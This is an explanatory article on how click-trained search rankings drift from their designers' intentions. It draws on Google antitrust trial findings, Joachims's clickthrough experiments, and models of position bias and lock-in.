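# How search engines that learn from their users drift from what their designers intended

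## What a search engine learns from the people who use it

A web search engine takes a few words from a user (the query) and returns a ranked list of web pages and other information. The large engines also record which results a person opens, how soon they return to the results page, and whether they give up and type something else. Engineers feed those records into the systems that rank results for later users. This has made search much better, but it also means that rankings depend partly on behaviour that earlier rankings helped produce.

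Most of what the public knows about how this process works concerns Google, because its engineers had to explain it under oath. The US Department of Justice and nearly every state sued the company for monopolising search, and the findings of fact in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) draw on the engineers' testimony and on internal documents. The court found that Google handled about 89% of general search queries in the United States in 2020, and almost 95% of those made on mobile devices. The findings describe Google's systems as witnesses knew them at the trial in late 2023, and the court labelled its own account of how they work "Greatly Simplified".

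### The path of a query

Suppose someone types "boston marathn route" in early April, a few weeks before the race. The search engine did most of the work of answering this query long before it was typed. A program called a crawler starts from a list of websites, copies their pages and follows the links to more pages. It never stops, because the web keeps changing. The engine organises the copies into a database called an index. A page outside the index cannot appear in the results, however good it is. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, out of trillions in total. Google divides the index into tiers by how fresh each page needs to be, and rebuilds the fresher tiers more often.

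When the query arrives, the engine first interprets it by correcting misspellings such as "marathn", adding synonyms, and treating "boston marathon" as one concept instead of two words. Retrieval then narrows millions of possible matches to tens of thousands. In the final stage, ranking, the engine selects several hundred candidates for detailed scoring and puts the best ten or so on the results page. These unpaid links appear alongside advertisements and panels of specialised information, such as flights, hotels or restaurants.

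### The path of the data

Our runner opens the top result, finds last year's map, returns within seconds, and opens the official page for this year's race. The engine records all of this in a query log, which is a record of what people searched for, what the engine showed them and in which order, and what they did. Glue, a Google dataset, shows how much a log can hold. The judge, following an expert witness, called it a "super query log" in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which dealt with remedies in the second stage of the Google case. An entry includes the query's text and language; the user's location and type of device; the ten links and whatever else appeared on the page; the user's clicks, cursor hovering and time spent there; and the engine's interpretation of the query, including its spelling corrections.

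When a runner opens a map from the search results and quickly comes back, engineers infer, without asking, that the map wasn't useful. This is implicit feedback: behaviour, such as clicks, reading time and rephrased queries, that engineers take as evidence of what users found useful. An internal Google document quoted in the court's 2024 opinion describes the inference this way: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." Its writer rightly added that this was grossly simplified. A person who comes back after five seconds may have found the wrong page, or may have read the one line they needed.

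The engine uses the log at every stage of the path, though not equally. Data on which sites people visit help Google decide what to crawl and how often, so it crawls a large newspaper more often than an obscure site. The spelling system learns from queries that people misspell and then retype correctly. Queries matter for the index because the engine has to hold pages on the things people ask about. John Giannandrea, a former head of search at Google, testified that clicks were not particularly important for indexing, but Douglas Oard, an expert witness, thought that they helped Google decide which pages to keep.

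The usual method of ranking search results is learning to rank, which means fitting a scoring function to data instead of writing it by hand. Engineers describe each pairing of a query and a page as a row of numbers, such as how often the query's words occur on the page, how many other sites link to it, and how old it is. They also need examples in which a person or an automated process has marked one page as better than another for the same query. A training procedure adjusts the function until the better pages tend to get higher scores, and the engine then applies the function to queries and pages outside the examples. At Google, part of the final score comes from click systems, some of which memorise clicks while others generalise from them.

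The marks can come from the log or from raters the company pays. A relevance judgment is a grade that a trained rater gives to a result for a query. Google has more than 10,000 such raters around the world, who all use the same published guidelines. Their grades cost far more than clicks and cover far fewer queries, but a rater who follows the guidelines is at least trying to answer the question that the engineers care about.

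A common way to turn such grades into one number is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It divides the grade at position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, so that lower results count for less, and adds up these values. It then divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ordering scores 1. If the marathon query returns last year's map (grade 1), this year's official page (grade 3) and a news report with the new route (grade 2), in that order, the total is 1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 3.89. The total for the best order is 4.76, so the nDCG is about 0.82.

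Raters are not fully independent of the system they grade. They cannot read billions of pages, so engineers typically give them the top few results from existing ranking systems, and a good page that no system retrieves never gets a grade. Raters also influence the results more closely than Google's public account might suggest. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, ratings "do not directly impact ranking". The court found in 2025 that one family of Google's ranking models relies mainly on a portion of 70 days of search logs and the scores of human raters. Both statements can be true if "directly" means only that a low grade does not push down the page that received it. Thousands of grades together still shape a model that ranks all pages.

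A feedback loop is a cycle in which a ranking influences users' behaviour and that behaviour, recorded in the log, influences later rankings. Chirag Shah, who studies search and recommendation systems at the University of Washington, describes the loop in Nieman Lab's *It’s not just a social media problem* (2021). Each click on a link adds weight to that link for that query, and enough clicks raise it on the page. People click more on higher links, a tendency known as position bias, so the new position brings in more clicks. Shah does not measure how strongly any real engine follows this mechanism. Clicks are one of many inputs to ranking, and engineers have long known about position bias.

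### What designers intend, and what counts as drift

Whether a ranking has departed from what its designers intended depends on what "intended" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and a ranking can fit one but not another.

What the designers intended can mean their stated goal, which for Google is to provide "the most useful and relevant information". That goal is uncontroversial, but nobody can compute which information meets it.

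What the designers intended can mean the metric that engineers chose to represent their goal. Before a change goes live, Google tries it on a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group on many measures, including what people click, how many queries they make, whether they abandon a query and how long they take to click a result. Raters also compare the old and new results side by side. In 2023 the company counted 16,871 live experiments, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 4,781 launches. Each of these measures is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want, and different proxies can give very different readings of the same event. According to the court's 2024 opinion, Google deliberately made its search worse for about three months in 2020, by one point on an internal quality score that depends on human raters. Removing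 all of Wikipedia from the index would lower that score by about half a point. Yet global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%, so anyone who watched only revenue would have seen little change. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, cautioned that a larger decline in quality might drive away a disproportionate number of users.

The phrase can also mean the behaviour that engineers would approve of if they saw it. Shah's example shows why this meaning is necessary. A person looks for a piano tuner, the engine offers a video of a cat at a piano, and the person clicks on it. If enough people do the same, a system that learns from clicks will keep offering the video. The click metric has gone up, and the stated goal is arguably too vague to settle whether the video was a good result, since the person did want to watch it. Yet it is hard to imagine a search engineer calling it a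 good answer to a request for a piano tuner. This standard is hypothetical, though, because with billions of searches a day, engineers see almost none of the pages their system produces.

Drift is a lasting change in what a ranking system shows that results from the system's own learning and that nobody decided on. This excludes brief changes, such as when a burst of odd clicks shifts a result for an afternoon. It also excludes deliberate changes, such as a new spam policy, which may rearrange millions of pages, and changes the engine did not learn, such as pages vanishing from the results because their website shut down. Drift can be good or bad, depending on which intention it is judged against. The cat video is drift that counts as a success by the click metric, though an engineer who saw it would call it a failure. Other drift might please everyone, as when a ranking comes to favour an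 excellent small site that no engineer has heard of.

Google reviews proposed changes to its search engine and says it launches one only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. But engineers also retrain existing ranking systems on fresh data. When newer clicks in that data change the order of results, someone has approved the retraining procedure, and quite possibly tested it, so the change was not entirely undecided, even though no one chose that particular outcome.

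Not every learned change can count as drift, or the word would cover most of what a search engine does well. In the marathon example, April's results ought to move from last year's race to this year's without an engineer arranging it by hand. Google has a set of systems for this called "query deserves freshness", which work partly by judging whether a topic is "hot". According to Search Engine Journal, the model does this by examining Google's own stream of queries and what news sites and blogs are writing about. Search Engine Journal also notes that a sports season may need new results every day or week, and a presidential election every four years. Engineers intended results to change in this way, even though nobody picked the morning on which the new route map overtook the old one. Users' behaviour is a good guide to this kind of change. The court found in 2024 that Google's older click-based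 systems could still beat large language models on freshness.

Annual events also affect how long a company keeps its data. A Google witness testified that the default period for keeping a user's search history had to exceed one year to preserve "annual seasonality". The company chose 18 months over 13 because 13 "felt like a really weird number". A record that includes last April shows that people who search for the marathon in spring want a route map, but it also contains a year of clicks on a map that is now outdated. The same data can therefore help or hinder the intended change in results, depending on how the ranking weighs a page's history against its date.

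### Four things that can move

A results page that looks different from last year's is therefore weak evidence of drift, because four things may have moved, separately or together.

The ranking model is the obvious example of a part of a search engine that learns from users. Engineers replace the model's components and retrain them on fresh data. Only changes that result from the learning, and that nobody chose, can be drift.

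What people search for and click on also changes, so even a model that is never updated would receive different queries each day. Danny Sullivan, who was Google's public liaison for search until August 2025, told a conference that month that 15% of each day's searches are new, PPC Land reported.

Publishers also change what they produce in response to the ranking. Google gives the example of someone who registers a domain name containing the words "best-places-to-eat-lunch" to rank higher for that query, and it runs a system to keep such names from getting too much credit. The effects of what publishers and searchers do are easily mistaken for the effects of the model. In 2018 a Facebook post about a deadly new spider set off a wave of searches, and Shah and his colleagues examined the top 100 Google results for "new deadly spider" in the first week. The story was false, and the results largely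 repeated it. In his essay, Shah attributes this to the feedback loop, in which people clicked on the false pages and so Google kept them at the top. That may be right, but one week of results cannot distinguish it from a more ordinary explanation, that many people suddenly searched for something that almost nobody had yet written about except those repeating the hoax.

The last is the data engineers use to judge success, and changes in it can hide changes everywhere else. Raters' grades go out of date. A rater who gave last year's marathon map the top grade was right at the time, but if engineers keep that grade, their nDCG will fall when the ranking correctly puts the new map first. Live metrics are always current, but they come from the same users whose habits the ranking has been shaping. If people get used to the cat videos and keep clicking on them, the engagement figures will look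 healthy throughout.

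## How queries and clicks are turned into rankings

To rank pages using a query log, engineers can have the engine look up which pages earlier users clicked after typing the same query, or they can fit a model to those users' behaviour and use it to score combinations of query and page that have never occurred. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, calls these approaches memorisation and generalisation. Google uses both. A misleading click in a memorised table mostly affects the query it belongs to, whereas a model can spread the same mistake to thousands of queries for which nobody has clicked anything.

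The line about a "positive reaction" quoted earlier comes from a presentation to Google's search staff at the end of 2016. Lehman, who gave the part on ranking, explained in testimony why Google needed clicks so badly. Computers could barely read at the time, he said, so Google played "this game of read by proxy", in which it showed people some text, observed their reactions and adopted them as its own. This was a rough substitute, because most people choose a link after reading only a short preview of the page.

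### A table of past clicks

Google's clearest example of memorisation is its Navboost system. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) reproduces testimony in which Lehman said, "Navboost is not a machine-learning system. It's just a big table." Each entry holds a click count for one query and one page. For "boston marathon route", the table might hold 9,000 clicks on last year's map, 400 on the official site and 12 on a runner's blog.

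Google breaks the frequencies down by location and type of device, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit containing notes of a conversation between Nayak and an expert witness. Google also uses the table to look up both the pages people clicked after a query and the queries that led people to a page.

Navboost adjusts the scores of pages mildly for rare queries and more dramatically for common ones, because a small number of clicks is weak evidence. Lehman gave the example of a rare query for which one person clicked one result and two people clicked another. Those clicks may have come from the United States while the current user is in Australia, and a third result may be better than either, but nobody looked far enough down the page to see it.

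Lehman did not go into the mathematics, but a standard way to get this effect is to give every page an imaginary history. If people click the average result 10% of the times it appears, an engineer can add 100 imaginary showings and 10 imaginary clicks to each page's record:

$$\text{estimated click rate} = \frac{\text{clicks} + 10}{\text{showings} + 100}$$

If the average click rate is 10%, an engineer might add 10 imaginary clicks and 100 imaginary showings to each page's counts. A page with 1 click in 2 showings then gets 11/102, or about 11%, which is barely above average. A page with 1,000 clicks in 2,000 showings gets 1,010/2,100, or about 48%, although both pages have a raw rate of 50%. Using 1,000 imaginary showings instead of 100 would make the ranking respond more slowly to real clicks.

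Google also has a system that memorises words, called Query-based Salient Terms (QBST), which the US District Court for the District of Columbia described in its 2024 findings. It identifies words and pairs of words that should appear prominently on pages relevant to a query, so that someone who types "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" gets pages about the White House. Google trains it on about 13 months of user data, the same period it uses for Navboost.

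A: Glue, the "super query log" from the previous section, is related to Navboost but covers the whole results page, so an engineer can see what people passed over as well as what they chose. Its contents came up again when Google appealed against the monopoly ruling on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in its enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, objected in a sworn declaration to having to share such data with competitors. The Glue data cover the preceding thirteen months of logs, according to the excerpts in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026).

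User data matter before ranking begins. The court found that they help determine which tier of the index a page belongs in, so the engine is more likely to score a recent copy of a popular page. Google's spelling system, which learns from misspellings across the web and in queries, lets the engine use everything it has recorded under "marathon" when somebody types "marathn".

### Turning clicks into preferences

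A table of clicks doesn't help with a query that nobody has typed before. Learning to rank can handle such queries, but to use the click log for it, engineers must first work out which pages the clicks indicate are better. They could simply treat every clicked page as good.

A click on a search result is weak evidence of how good the page is in absolute terms, because users pick the most promising links from whatever the engine shows them. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), by the Cornell University computer scientist Thorsten Joachims, supports this with figures from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. LASER had run with three different ranking functions, and people who judged the rankings found them substantially different in quality. Yet the average position of the links that users clicked was almost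 the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04.

Joachims proposed treating clicks as comparisons, with a clicked result taken to be probably more relevant than every unclicked result above it. Suppose someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks the links in positions 1, 3 and 7. If they read from top to bottom, they saw link 2 before clicking link 3 and decided against it. The engine can infer that link 3 is probably more relevant than link 2, and that link 7 is probably more relevant than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. It can infer nothing about link 1, which had no links above it, or about links 8 to 10, which the person may never have seen.

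This rule yields no preference between the two pages visited by the runner in the previous section, who clicked last year's map, came straight back and clicked the official page. Both pages received a click, and the rule ignores the quick return, even though it is the most informative thing the runner did. The rule yields a preference for the official page only when another runner notices the old date in the preview, skips the map and clicks the official page below it.

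To fit a scoring function to such comparisons, Joachims developed a method called Ranking SVM. The letters stand for support vector machine, a technique for separating two classes of examples by as wide a margin as possible. Let $\Phi(q,d)$ be the row of numbers that describes query $q$ and page $d$, and let $w$ be a list of weights, one for each number. The page's score is $w\cdot\Phi(q,d)$, the weighted sum. For every pair in which a user preferred page $d_i$ to page $d_j$, the method asks for

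$$w\cdot\Phi(q,d_i) \;\ge\; w\cdot\Phi(q,d_j) + 1 - \xi_{ij}, \qquad \xi_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The preferred page should win by at least 1. Users contradict each other, so usually no set of weights satisfies every pair, and $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair falls short. The procedure chooses the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot w + C\sum \xi_{ij}.$$

The sum is the total shortfall, $\tfrac12 w\cdot w$ penalises large weights, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily the shortfall counts relative to that penalty. Joachims used this compromise because finding the weights that satisfy the most pairs is computationally intractable in general. The compromise has no local optima worse than the best solution, so a computer can't get stuck in one.

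In this example, each page has two features: the share of the query's words in its title and whether it names this year's race. Last year's map has the values (1, 0) and the official page has (0.6, 1). With weights of (1, 0), the map scores 1 and the official page 0.6. The official page should score 2, one more than the map, so the shortfall is 1.4, and with $C = 1$ the quantity to minimise is 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9. Weights of (1, 1.4) raise the official page's score to 2, which removes the shortfall and lowers the total to 1.48. The new weights apply to all queries, so the engine will also favour pages that name the current year in searches for Boston cream pie, until other clicks correct it.

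If this were the only pair, the best solution would even give a negative weight to matching the query's words, since the losing page matched them better. Training on clicks has this problem more generally, because under Joachims's rule the winner always ranked below the loser, so reversing the ranking would satisfy every comparison. To stabilize the training, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked page, in which it had to rank above pages picked at random. These kept the learned ranking somewhat close to the original ones.

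Joachims tested the method in late 2001 on about 20 researchers and students of artificial intelligence at the University of Dortmund. They used Striver, an engine he had built that pooled results from Google and four other engines. In about three weeks it collected 260 queries with at least one click, and he trained a ranking function on those. He then merged the function's results with Google's in a single list, without showing users where each link came from. On 29 of 88 queries people clicked more of the learned function's top links, on 13 they clicked more of Google's, and on the other 46 there was no difference. The result was statistically significant, though it applies to a small group with similar interests.

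The learned weights moved pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, up the ranking, as one would expect for a group of researchers. The ranking improved on average, but the weights also moved pages from Finland down, a rule that nobody had chosen. Joachims called the weights reasonable for these users, but the users in Dortmund probably had no objection to Finnish pages, and the penalty may have come from a few skipped links.

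### Learning from searches that fail

A search engine cannot learn about a good page from clicks on results that don't include it. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) addresses this problem by using clicks from a query chain, a series of searches for the same thing. At the Cornell University library, for example, people looking for the Lexis Nexis database often typed "Lexis Nexus" first. Users usually try again after a failed search, so the page they eventually click is evidence of what the failed search should have returned.

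The engine first has to decide which queries belong together in a chain. Radlinski and Joachims sorted 1,285 library queries by hand and found that two queries from the same internet address within half an hour belonged to the same chain 91.6% of the time. A trained classifier did slightly better, but they decided the improvement was not worth the computation.

They then applied six rules to infer which pages people preferred. Two rules work on a single query. A clicked page is preferred to the unclicked pages above it, and a clicked top result is preferred to an unclicked second result. Another two make the same comparisons but apply them to the previous query in the chain, on the assumption that the person wanted the same thing in both searches. The last two compare results across searches. A page clicked in the later search is preferred to pages the person skipped in the earlier search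 or, if they clicked nothing in the earlier search, to its top two results.

To see how often these rules are right, Radlinski and Joachims recorded 16 people searching for answers to set questions and asked five judges to rank the pages by relevance. The judges agreed with each other on 86.4% of the pairs where both had a preference. The original rule from 2002 matched their preferences 78.2% of the time. The best rule, for cases where the earlier search had no clicks, matched them 84.5% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other. When the earlier search did have a click, the figure for comparisons across searches fell to 68%, possibly because people who clicked something the first time had already found part of what they wanted.

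The model has a weight for every combination of a word and a page, along with features for a page's position in the original ranking. Its largest positive weight connected the word "lexus" to the library's Lexis Nexis page. A search for "lexus" had previously returned nothing, but now the right page came first, although nobody had written a spelling rule. The model partly memorizes associations, but for words instead of whole queries, so this one applies to any query containing "lexus", including one from a student writing about cars. Radlinski and Joachims listed words with two meanings among the problems they had yet to study.

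They also put a limit on how fast clicks could change the order. The model has 28 features for a page's original position, and each must have at least a minimum weight, $w_{\min}$. The page that originally came first collects all 28 of them. A page that was missing from the original results can overtake it only if

$$\text{word weight of new page} \;>\; 28\,w_{\min} + \text{word weight of old top page}.$$

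The training procedure penalises large weights, so it takes a good deal of evidence to produce one. A higher minimum makes the ranking harder to change. The "lexus" correction was easier because there was no old top page to overtake.

Radlinski and Joachims trained the model on 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks from the second half of 2004 and tested it on library users over the following winter. In a list that merged results from the new and old rankings, users favoured the new one on 32% of about 1,200 queries and the old one on 20%, with no difference on the rest. Users also favoured the new ranking over a version trained without query chains, by 17% to 13%.

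People searching for "NDLF" wanted the website of the National Digital Library Foundation and kept getting old meeting notes. The model learned to rank the notes lower, but clicks could not make it return the site's main page, which was not in the index. Radlinski and Joachims noted that the new ranking was already gathering new clicks, and they expected another round of training to improve it further. Their experiment covers a single round, so it cannot show whether the ranking would keep improving once the model was learning from clicks on its own results.

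### Models that fill the gaps

Ranking SVM gives a misplaced pair the same weight whether it is at the top or near the bottom of the list. LambdaMART, a later method from Microsoft researchers that search engineers came to use widely, weights each pair by how much nDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. In the earlier marathon example, swapping last year's map with the official page would raise nDCG from 0.82 to 0.97, while swapping it with the news report would raise it only to 0.92, so the first pair gets about 1.5 times the weight of the second. LambdaMART builds its scoring function from hundreds of small decision trees, each of which reduces the errors left by the ones before it. Engineers can train it on raters' grades or on grades derived from clicks.

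Neural models replace many hand-made features with learned ones. Google's RankEmbed turns the query and the page each into a long list of numbers, then scores the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers so that queries and pages with similar meanings get similar lists. A page about "the 26.2-mile course from Hopkinton" can then score well for "boston marathon route" without sharing a word with it.

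Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of search data, according to the US Department of Justice's notes of the call with Nayak. In 2025, the court mentioned 70 days of logs for the RankEmbed family, so the two figures may refer to different versions. Nayak described the model as extremely fast and very good on common queries, but said it could do poorly on rare ones. This weakness matters because the system is supposed to fill gaps, and most of the gaps are in rare queries.

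Reid's declaration confirms that Google uses searchers' data to train and operate RankEmbed. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, writes in Search Engine Journal's *User Data Is Important In Google Search, Per Liz Reid’s DOJ Filing* that a later version of RankEmbed reorders the results of Google's traditional systems. She also concludes that user satisfaction is website owners' most important goal, which goes well beyond the declaration.

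The court found in 2024 that Google's newer signals needed only 1 billion examples from user data, whereas older ones used up to 1 trillion. Lehman had expected machines to need records of human behaviour to learn what language means, and was surprised when very large models learned this from text alone. In about 2018 Google tried using a language model called BERT to pick a short answer to show above the results, and it beat all the existing systems combined by a large margin. MUM, a larger model trained on web text and some click data, reached what Lehman called essentially human-level performance on one of Google's measures. Google built the language models LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2 without any user data.

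Google kept the click table, adding the scores from its language models to those from Navboost and QBST and balancing them against each other. In another set of notes, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim named three basic signals Google uses to estimate whether a page is on topic: anchors, meaning links from other pages; the body, meaning the words on the page itself; and clicks, which historically meant how long a user stayed before returning to the results. Engineers can adjust most of these signals by hand. A page's score also depends on its general quality, which hardly varies from one query to another.

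Cutting the number of examples a thousandfold does not necessarily reduce the influence of clicks by as much, because a model trained on one month of behaviour still learns that month's habits and applies them to queries that nobody typed that month. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience, but several of its models still learn partly from clicks.

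### How much the data help

Google's witnesses and the government's agreed that each additional query is worth less than the last, but disagreed about how soon this starts to matter. As an illustration, Lehman said the chance that Google has already seen an incoming query grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of past queries. At that rate, going from 1 billion queries to 10 billion raises the chance as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many new queries. The benefit therefore also levels off for a table like Navboost, which depends on having seen the query before.

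The court accepted that returns from more data diminish but found that the point at which this happens was "far from established". Nayak himself testified that the total value of the data keeps rising a little as Google collects more. Douglas Oard, an expert witness, said that a small search engine improves at an increasing rate at first. He and another witness also noted that Google pays to store and process the data, which it presumably would not do if the data were worthless.

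Scale makes the clearest difference for rare queries. By the court's count, Google received nine times as many queries a day in 2024 as all its US rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Michael Whinston, an economist, compared 3.7 million different query phrases from Google and Bing and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Thirteen months of Google's data amounted to more than 17 years of Bing's. These figures do not measure how much the extra data improves Google's results. The Dortmund and Cornell experiments do measure an improvement, from a few hundred queries at Dortmund and a few thousand at Cornell, but both involved tiny groups of users, and the Cornell experiment used a collection of about 13,500 pages.

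Google had a stake in what it said about the value of its data. At the trial, it suited Google to say that more data brought little extra benefit, because the government argued that its huge share of searches kept competitors from catching up. By January 2026 Google was trying to stop a court order to share data, and Reid declared that handing over proprietary information would cause the company "immediate and irreparable harm". The two positions are compatible, since data of little further use to Google could still be valuable to a small competitor.

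More clicks also do not help if engineers cannot interpret them. Lehman once gave a talk to Google's search leadership because he feared that the results page was becoming too busy. He reasoned that the ranking systems would learn less from people's clicks if people could not easily understand the previews. Page designers can therefore change what the ranking systems learn without changing the systems themselves, and Lehman thought that few of them realised this.

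### How fast behaviour can change a ranking

The longer the data window, the more slowly a table like Navboost responds to change. Suppose people click on the results for a query at a steady rate, and all choose one page until a better one appears, then all switch to it. If every click counts equally, the new page overtakes the old one once more than half the window falls after the switch. With a 13-month window, this takes about six and a half months. Before 2017, Google trained Navboost on 18 months of data, so the same change would have taken nine months. Nayak mentioned windows of 90 and 60 days for newer machine-learning models, which would shorten this to 45 and 30 days.

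Ranking by a simple count of clicks works even less well for seasonal queries. If 10,000 people clicked last year's marathon map in the weeks before the race, this year's map needs 10,000 clicks to catch up. If people search at the same rate, it will reach that number around race day, too late for the runners. Counting clicks over a shorter period would solve this, but it would lose the seasonal evidence described earlier.

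In practice Google uses several methods to rank results for new topics. Lehman described a "fast response system" meant to use clicks on a new topic as soon as they arrive, and another component that uses the dates on news articles. Old-fashioned word matching also helps, because it works even for a word that no one has used before. "COVID" was such a word in early 2020, and many of Google's systems lacked synonyms for it. Google's engineers made what Lehman called "a crash effort" to update them. He said this would have been unnecessary if all the parts of the search engine had handled freshness properly.

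How quickly a trained model responds to changes in people's behaviour depends on how often engineers retrain it, as well as on the window of data they use. New clicks do not change the model's weights until the next training run. Suppose engineers retrain a model every 30 days on the latest 90 days of data, and people's behaviour changes just after a run. The model stays the same for 30 days. One third of the data for the next version then reflects the new behaviour, two thirds for the version after that, and all of it only after 90 days. If engineers never retrain the model, it will keep applying the old habits indefinitely. The public version of Nayak's notes gives the windows but no retraining schedule, so outsiders cannot work out the actual delay at Google.

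The window also determines how long a mistake stays in the data. If a hoax page attracts clicks for one week, those clicks drop out of a 13-month table 13 months later. In the meantime, they may raise the page's ranking, which would lead more people to click it. Those later clicks are still in the table when the original ones expire, so the page can keep its higher ranking long after the hoax has been forgotten.

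## How an early lead can become permanent

A page can keep a high place after the clicks that put it there have expired, because people mostly click what is near the top. A query log alone doesn't show how many of those clicks are due to position, because a good search engine puts the best pages first, and people would click those most even if they ignored the order. To separate the two causes, researchers at Cornell tracked where people looked on the results page and then secretly changed the order of Google's results.

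### What people look at and what they click

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in which 34 Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students wrote their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. A camera recorded their fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds when the eye rests on one spot and takes in most of what it reads. The recordings were usable for 29 students.

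The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but their attention fell faster from the third result down. It dropped again after the sixth, because only five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. This pattern causes position bias, in which higher results get more clicks because more people see them. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) points out that position bias makes it difficult for an engine to distribute attention according to relevance.

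But the students' first click was far more often on the top result than on the second, which a difference in visibility could hardly explain. Either the top result was usually better, or people clicked it because it was on top. To find out which, the researchers recruited 22 more students and randomly assigned each to see Google's results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse. None of the students suspected that results had been reordered. Judges separately ranked the result previews by how promising they looked. Radlinski and Joachims also used these students' searches to check their rules for query chains.

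The table counts the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links.

| Order shown | More promising preview | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students picked the better preview more often when it came first, which suggests that order influenced their choices. In the normal order, they picked it 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. In the swapped order, they picked it 15 times out of 16 when it came first and 7 times out of 17 when it came second.

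Joachims and his colleagues called this trust bias, the tendency to click a high result because the engine placed it there. The journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), concludes only that position influences the decision to click, and offers trust as a conjecture. That caution seems right, because some students who chose a worse first link may have taken the first acceptable one without seeing the better one below. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. The counts don't distinguish students who missed the better link from those who read both previews and deferred to Google. They also come from a small group in which each student contributed several results pages, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction was the same in both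 orders.

The students considered more than the order of the results. When the researchers reversed that order, the average position of a clicked link moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But the links the students clicked were also somewhat worse, by the judges' ranking, than those clicked in the normal order, so a link can collect clicks because the links around it are poor.

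Clicks that agree with the existing order can also look like better evidence than they are. One rule the researchers tested treats a clicked link as better than an unclicked link directly below it. They calculated that this rule would be right 62.4% of the time for a person who clicked the top link on every page without reading anything. Google's order was already fairly good, so a rule that repeats it will often be right. An engine that learned from such clicks would reinforce its ranking without learning anything about the pages.

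### Two pages and a lead that lasts

The simplest way to put position bias into numbers is the position-based model. It treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click on page } d \text{ at rank } k) = e_k \times r_d$$

Here $e_k$ is the examination probability, the chance that a user looks at rank $k$, and $r_d$ is the page's relevance, the chance that a user who looks at the page will click on it.

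Suppose page A has a relevance of 0.4 and page B has 0.6, so B is better. Users look at rank 1 with probability 0.9 and at rank 2 with probability 0.45.

| Page on top | Click rate of A | Click rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | 0.45 × 0.6 = 27% |
| B | 0.45 × 0.4 = 18% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |

Whichever page is on top gets more clicks, so if A starts there, an engine that ranks by raw clicks will keep it there. More data will not help. After 1,000 searches the log contains about 360 clicks on A and 270 on B, and after a million the evidence for the wrong order is overwhelming. This is also worse for users, who would click 72 times per 100 searches with B on top but click only 63 times with A on top. Engineers can't see this difference in the live figures, which cover only searches with A on top.

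A keeps its lead as long as its click rate at rank 1 is higher than B's at rank 2:

$$e_1 r_A > e_2 r_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{r_B}{r_A} < \frac{e_1}{e_2}$$

Lock-in occurs when the top page's advantage in attention is greater than its rival's advantage in relevance. B is 1.5 times as relevant as A, but users are twice as likely to look at rank 1 as at rank 2, so B stays second. If B's relevance were 0.9, it would be 2.25 times as relevant as A, and its click rate at rank 2 would be 40.5%, enough to overtake A.

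Trust bias makes lock-in easier. If people who look at the top result are 20% more likely to click it just because it is on top, B has to be 2.4 times as relevant as A instead of twice. Trust bias could matter more than visibility between the first two ranks, since the Cornell students looked at both almost equally often. Further down, visibility probably matters more. A page climbing the results only has to beat the page directly above it at each step, so the hardest steps are where attention drops sharply, such as at the edge of the screen or the start of the second page of results.

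An early lead may be pure luck. Suppose A and B both start with no clicks, and the engine ranks them by total clicks and breaks ties with a coin toss. Suppose also that a click on one page does not affect the chance of a click on the other. B usually ends up permanently on top, but A does in about 19% of cases.

A small head start makes this much more likely. With A on top, 26.3% of searches produce a click on A alone and 17.3% produce a click on B alone. Other searches leave the gap between them unchanged. By a standard result about random walks, the chance that B ever closes a gap of $n$ clicks is

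$$\left(\frac{17.3}{26.3}\right)^n.$$

If A went online slightly earlier and has a lead of 10 clicks, B has about a 1.5% chance of ever catching up. With a lead of 20 clicks, the chance is roughly 1 in 4,000.

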